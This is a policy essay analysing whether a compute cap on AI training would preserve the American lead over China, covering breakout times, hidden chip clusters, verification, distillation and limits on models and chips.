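Pilz and colleagues explain how capabilities can spread widely while the leader stays ahead. As chips and methods improve, training a model of a given quality costs less, which they call the access effect. Training one image classifier cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let a developer train a better model on a given budget, which they call the performance effect. Developers with large budgets benefit from this too, so they have usually trained a better model by the time smaller developers can afford to train today's best one.

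A cap would keep the access effect, in which better algorithms let more developers reach a given level of capability. But it would remove much of the leader's benefit from a large budget, because nobody could use more than the permitted compute on a training run. The leader's old model would stay ahead only until new models matched it. After that, both sides would train at the same limit, and a lead would have to come from methods, data or inference.

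Without a cap, the leader could also increase its budget faster than its rivals, as large developers have done in the past. If new methods save the most compute in the largest runs, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found for the transformer, a follower with a smaller budget would benefit less than the leader from the same invention. Pilz and colleagues add that sufficiently capable models might help the leader design better chips and algorithms, which would widen the gap further.

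### Comparing a cap with open competition

The next table compares possible outcomes after five years. The leader starts with a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the trailing power with one trained with 5 × 10^24, a ratio of 100. Later ratios are of effective compute, which includes improvements in methods. Both sides learn the same methods, neither improves its old model, and the trailing power has enough chips to train up to the cap.

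| Course of events | Ratio after five years |
|---|---|
| No cap; leader's compute grows 5-fold a year, trailing power's 3-fold | About 1,300 |
| No cap; both grow 5-fold a year | 100 |
| No cap; leader's grows 3-fold a year, trailing power's 6-fold | About 3 |
| Cap of 5 × 10^25; methods improve 3-fold a year | 1 |
| Cap of 10^24; methods improve 3-fold a year | About 2 |
| Cap of 10^24; methods stop improving | 100 |

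If the leader's compute is growing faster, the trailing power does better under any of these caps than under open competition. Even the cap that freezes the ratio at 100 leaves it much closer to the leader. If the trailing power's compute is growing faster, that cap gives it by far its worst outcome. The two caps that allow methods to improve still compare well with open competition, because they stop the leader from using its larger supply of chips for bigger runs.

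Besides a small ratio, a trailing power might want to match the leader's starting model soon. With its compute and methods each improving threefold a year, it would do so in 2.1 years without a cap, but under a cap of 10^24 it would take 5.7 years. A government that wanted AI mainly for its own economy might mind this delay more than the size of the American lead, while one that feared American military superiority might accept the delay.

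Realistic growth rates depend largely on chips. Astral Codex Ten, which argues for keeping the American lead, cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with large exports of advanced American chips. Over time, the ratio between the two countries' totals moves toward the ratio between their additions. Since the American total is already several times China's, that ratio would rise under the first projection and fall under the last. American export policy could therefore decide whether a cap helped or hurt China's relative position.

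The effect of a cap on the American lead also depends on how long it lasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up with American chip production. Rhodium Group thinks China's ability to compete in computing power will ultimately depend on building its own supply chain for AI chips. If that takes until the mid-2030s, a five-year cap would cover years in which China would probably have fallen further behind without one. A thirty-year cap combined with an effective ban on research would also cover the years in which China might otherwise have overtaken the United States.

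## Whether a trailing power has reason for suspicion, and what could answer it

According to the argument from the test ban, a trailing power has reason to distrust a compute cap. It might expect the cap to leave it further behind than it would otherwise have been, or distrust the leader's intention in proposing the cap. It might also fear breakout, in which the leader abandons the agreement and trains a much stronger model before anyone else can respond.

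Each suspicion can be right while the others are wrong. People who care only about safety could design a cap that happens to preserve the leader's advantage for decades. A leader could also propose a cap to stay ahead, then lose its lead within three years because better methods made its old models obsolete.

The suspicion that a cap would preserve the US lead is better supported if the agreement is long and also restricts research than if it is short. But no government can be sure how large the gap would be without a cap, so China would also have to judge what the United States wants and what it could do if it left the agreement.

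### What Americans have said they want

In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. In its preferred scenario, American companies release a major new model in 2028 that China doesn't match until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic proposes closing gaps in export controls, acting against distillation and promoting American AI abroad, but it doesn't propose a cap on training compute. American developers would keep training larger models, while Chinese developers would have fewer chips and less access to American models.

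The paper still gives China a reason to worry about the timing of a cap. Anthropic believes that talks with China on AI safety will go best when the United States has a large advantage. An American government that acted on this view would negotiate when the gap was wide, and a cap would then preserve more of it. At the growth rates used earlier, a follower allowed to use only as much compute as its own largest past training run would need 15 months to close a six-month lead, but almost five years to close a 24-month lead.

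In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the AI industry must slow itself down and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. But he wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

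American politicians who want to keep the lead have mostly opposed a slowdown. President Trump dismissed calls for one because "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. If these politicians thought a cap would keep China behind, they would have a reason to support it. Scher and colleagues, who want a cap, count the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. This is evidence against the idea that Americans designed the cap to hold China down.

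That could change if a president ever sent such a treaty to the Senate, where it would need a two-thirds majority. Some senators would worry more about China than about superintelligence. The president's officials would be tempted to tell them that a freeze suits the country that is ahead, as John Holum told a Senate subcommittee about the test ban in 1998, and Chinese officials would read the transcript.

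### What Chinese officials and state media have said

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American calls for a slowdown by saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Sputnik's *中国外交部：散播各种威胁叙事只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) gives the Chinese wording, in which "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". It also reports that the question was about Elon Musk and others, who wanted AI companies to slow down and thought China's strength in AI might endanger American security. Guo may have been objecting to the remark about China more than to the slowdown, and he didn't say whether China would accept a limit on training.

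He was more conciliatory the next day. He called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to play the main role.

When the Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusations of distillation, it said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

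Global Times, a state-run newspaper, went further in an editorial on 13 September, saying Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that the editorial accused him of wanting to strangle China's development and widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown with Beijing. The editorial said this plan included a ban on selling China chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights against theft.

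Of these Chinese texts, this comes closest to the argument that a cap would freeze the leader's advantage. The editorial's proposed sequence of widening the gap and then slowing down would make a later cap more valuable to the United States, but the editorial does not list a cap among its measures.

Three days later, the same newspaper quoted Chinese experts as saying that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who reject a moratorium both aim to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). This view is hard to test because it treats support for a slowdown and opposition to one as signs of the same motive.

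The complaints in these statements are about export controls, accusations of theft and exclusion from rule-making. The analyst Lizzi C. Lee told AP that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them", and a cap enforced through the supply of chips could look like one. No official quoted in the statements compares a compute cap with the test ban or objects that American developers would keep their old models and training records. Chinese weapons scientists did make a similar argument about nuclear testing in the 1990s, so Chinese officials would hardly need outsiders to suggest it.

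### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In late September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

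Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the dialogue's aims before the next summit included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

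Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" AI regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

None of these agreements limits training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved about as much as the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The incident channel could still make a cap easier to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would have to agree on when to notify each other.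 A cap would need similar reporting rules for training runs.

### How quickly each side could leave

How long a breakout takes depends mostly on how many chips the state has. Suppose a state leaves an agreement and trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute used for the leader's old model in the earlier examples. The United States has about 14 million H100 equivalents and China about 2 million. If each could use a tenth of its chips for the run, at half their peak speed, the United States would finish in 12 weeks and China in 19 months. Even if China began its own run on the day the United States left, American developers would have their new model more than 16 months before Chinese developers had theirs.

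Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. China's run would then take 11 times as long as the American one, instead of 7.

The leader's old models and records would also help it. To choose the settings for a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the leader would extrapolate by a factor of 10, from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the trailing power would extrapolate by a factor of 1,000, from 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A mistake could waste many months of the trailing power's computing. The leader could also start reinforcement learning on its strongest old model the day it left the agreement, and use that model to write and check the code for the new run.

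A breakout on this scale would be visible. It would take more than a million chips, most of them in data centres that inspectors already monitored, and the leader would have to send those inspectors home. Scher and colleagues list disrupting forbidden AI development as a possible means of enforcement. But a Chinese attack on American data centres would risk a nuclear war, so the United States might not believe that China would carry one out.

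At present, leaving would also hurt China more than the United States. China still buys foreign chips, and the United States and its allies could cut off the supply if China left. The United States does not depend on Chinese chips to a comparable degree. If China builds its own supply chain, it will have less to lose by leaving, and American officials will have more reason to fear that it might.

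### Why some Americans think a cap would help China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants limits on AI because it would gain from them. They say China intends to cheat. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in AI models and hardware, so it would gain a "net advantage" from slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, which also rejects the idea that the freeze on nuclear testing favoured the United States.

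The case is strongest when the two reasons work together. Without a cap, a small secret programme would have to keep pace with American companies training ever larger models, but under a cap the models it had to match would stop growing. If China hid 20,000 H100s, about 1 percent of its total, and ran them at half speed, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. In 19 months it could match the compute used to train the leader's old model.

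Finding those chips would be difficult. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is 65 times the size of the hidden programme. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies look for secret sites using supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. With cooling, 20,000 H100s might draw 30 megawatts, which would stand out in an office building but not in a large factory.

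Dodge and Hochberg also say that effective verification is impossible because companies keep their models secret. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that monitors would need deep access to models, data and code, which developers and governments would be unlikely to grant. They expect rivals to use any American restraint to catch up or even race ahead.

The secrecy objection is stronger against a treaty on what models may do than against a training cap, which inspectors can check largely by watching the chips. But it still applies to a cap, since MIRI's draft would have inspectors read the code for monitored runs, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information.

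The claim that only China would cheat is harder to defend. American law might restrain a company better than it would restrain a secret government programme. The United States ran small nuclear experiments during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and chose not to call them tests. It would also gain more from cheating on the same scale. With 1 percent of its chips, it could repeat the computation behind the leader's old model in 12 weeks.

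Dodge and Hochberg say China has a strong preference for international arms control on AI, but neither of the Foreign Ministry's September statements asks for a limit on training. China's reply to Amodei's proposal was hostile, though a government that gains from slowing others down might be expected to welcome an American proposal to slow down. Amodei had tied his proposal to chip restrictions, however, so the reply doesn't show how China would respond to a cap alone.

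### Whether both sides can reasonably expect to lose

If governments care only about their position relative to each other, one side's loss is the other's gain. Suppose the United States leads China by 10 points and would still do so after five years under a cap. American officials who think their lead would otherwise have grown to 25 points expect to lose 15 points under the cap. Chinese officials who think they would otherwise have drawn level expect to lose 10. The two forecasts can't both be right, but each can be reasonable because nobody knows how fast chip supplies and training methods will improve. McGuire told a panel that the United States has the advantage while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Such forecasts are most likely to conflict in that situation.

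| Question | Why China might expect to lose | Why the United States might expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen without a cap? | China would overtake the United States | The American lead would grow |
| How fast would methods improve under a cap? | Slowly, so old American models would stay ahead | Quickly, so old American models would soon be obsolete |
| Could China distil those models? | No, because developers would withhold them | Yes, through customer accounts or existing transcripts |
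| Who would break the agreement? | The United States, openly and with more chips | China, in secret |

Both governments could be right to fear that the other will break the agreement, since China might have hidden a cluster and the United States might also leave in a crisis. Even if they agreed on every forecast of chips and methods, they could still refuse a cap if each gave more weight to the risk of betrayal than to the benefits of an agreement that held.

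Both countries could also accept a cap that set them back. Its purpose is to prevent a disaster that would strike both, and a government that thought such a disaster likely might accept a weaker relative position in exchange. Scher and colleagues make this judgement about the United States.

### What a lead is worth

A country with a modest nuclear arsenal can deter a country with a much better one if some of its warheads would survive a surprise attack. This is part of the reason China could safely stop testing while it was behind.

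People disagree about whether a second-best AI model gives its owner comparable protection. Anthropic thinks a lead would matter a great deal, because an army could put a new ability to use within weeks and AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. It quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, by saying that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Bessent has said that nothing else will matter if China takes the lead. Both Anthropic and the US government stand to benefit if others accept this view. For ordinary business, a model slightly behind the best may be good enough, and AP notes that Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable.

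How well a weaker model protects against hacking depends on whether it finds the same flaws as the stronger one. Suppose two countries use the same program, which contains 1,000 hidden flaws. The leader's model finds 600, the trailing power's model finds 400, and each country repairs what it finds in its own systems. If the weaker model finds only flaws that the stronger one also finds, the leader has repaired all 400. The trailing power then has none to use, while the leader has 200. If the models find flaws independently, the leader has repaired only 60 percent of the 400. The trailing power then has 160 flaws to use and the leader has 360, so each can still harm the other.

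A lead in AI would be most dangerous if it weakened nuclear deterrence. Scher and colleagues include this among the risks of advanced AI, because a state might attack first if it thought it could escape retaliation. An AI system might help locate missile submarines or disable the systems leaders use to order a launch. The Shenzhen understanding wouldn't prevent such a first strike, since a person could still order it.

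A cap could preserve the leader's advantage but make it less threatening. The advantage would be limited to existing models and whatever improvements developers could still make to them. Without a cap, a lead of the same length might one day mean that only one country had a model that could disable the other's defences. Whether a cap is a good bargain for China depends on what the best existing models can do, which outsiders cannot fully judge when developers withhold them.

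### Extending the limit to post-training and distillation

Negotiators could try to answer the suspicion about the cap's effect by restricting more of what the leader would do with its old models. India tried something similar when it proposed extending the test ban to any release of nuclear energy. That would have stopped some of the leading nuclear powers' laboratory experiments, but not their computer simulations. A compute cap could cover more of the leader's substitutes than India's proposal would have, because large post-training runs need many chips in one network, and inspectors can monitor those chips.

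The limit would have to apply to all further training of a model combined, so that a developer couldn't avoid it by training in stages. It would also have to count a teacher model's training toward the total for each of its student models, as Anthony Aguirre proposes.

This rule would also hurt the trailing power. Chinese developers have used distillation and post-training to make up for having fewer chips, and they would lose both under the rule. Developers also use post-training to correct models, for example by teaching them to refuse requests for help with weapons. An exception for safety work would allow this, but someone would have to decide which improvements counted as safety.

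Reinforcement learning is hard to tell apart from running a model for users because much of the computation in both is generating answers. Inspectors could compute a fingerprint of a model's weights, a short number that almost certainly changes if any weight changes, and check it again a month later. An unchanged fingerprint would show that nobody had trained that copy, but the developer might have trained another copy elsewhere. It would be harder still to prove that a student model was trained on a particular teacher model's outputs.

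India's experience also suggests that a good technical case may not be enough to broaden a treaty, because Western delegations preferred a text that left their laboratory programmes alone. An AI leader that expected to benefit from post-training would have the same reason to prefer a cap that left it out.

### Retiring the strongest old models, or sharing them

Retiring old models would remove the advantage more directly. Governments could ban only models trained with more computation than the trailing power's largest past run, whereas Andrea Miotti's draft bans every model above the cap. In the earlier example, both sides would keep models trained with up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the leader would give up the one trained with 5 × 10^26. Its customers would lose their best services, and its developers would lose a large source of income. Because the leader would bear almost all of the loss,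 its agreement would also be good evidence that it wasn't proposing the cap to stay ahead.

Nobody could prove that the leader had deleted every copy of a retired model, and even a ban on running it would be hard to enforce. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, and a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The leader could therefore run a retired model of that size without using a monitored site. Sixteen chips could serve only a few people at a time, but those people might be weapons designers or the team preparing a breakout.

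The leader could instead let the trailing power use its old models. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes to attract countries to their agreement, and that offer could also include the models. If access went through the leader's data centres, the leader could see every question and cut the service off in a dispute, so a Chinese ministry would be foolish to ask it military questions. China would also want proof that it was getting the same model as American users. Inspectors from both countries could check the fingerprint of the weights in a jointly supervised data centre, though the leader might still keep an improved version elsewhere.

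Handing over the weights would solve these problems but could not be undone. The recipient could remove the model's safeguards, train it further or let it leak to others. American officials would object strongly. Anthropic cites a US government test in which one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the test is evidence of a risk in sharing a model that can find software flaws or assist with biological weapons. Amodei's proposals would instead protect weights more tightly.

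### Limiting the number of chips

None of these changes would prevent a breakout by a leader with seven times as many chips. A limit on chips could, depending on its design. If both countries gave up half their chips, the American run in the breakout example would take 24 weeks and the Chinese one more than three years. Each side would have longer to react, but the American head start would double to about 33 months, so in that respect equal percentage cuts would make the danger worse for China.

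Equal ceilings would remove the head start. If each country could keep 2 million H100 equivalents, the United States would have to give up about 12 million. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000, which would make the surplus worth about $375 billion. Most of those chips also serve customers or run experiments unrelated to a breakout. With a higher ceiling, the United States would give up fewer chips, but China would need permission to buy more foreign chips or time to make its own to reach it, and the United States would have to relax the export controls that now protect its lead.

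A less expensive approach would keep the chips in use but move them into monitored data centres, as MIRI's draft requires. That would help inspectors detect a breakout early, but it wouldn't make the two sides equally fast once one of them had decided to leave the agreement.

Any ceiling would also require an agreed count of chips. China would have to declare chips smuggled in against American law, and it would gain by leaving some out. The United States would be relying on that declaration when it gave up millions of its own chips. Inspectors could check the chips China showed them, but they would still have to search for any it had left out.
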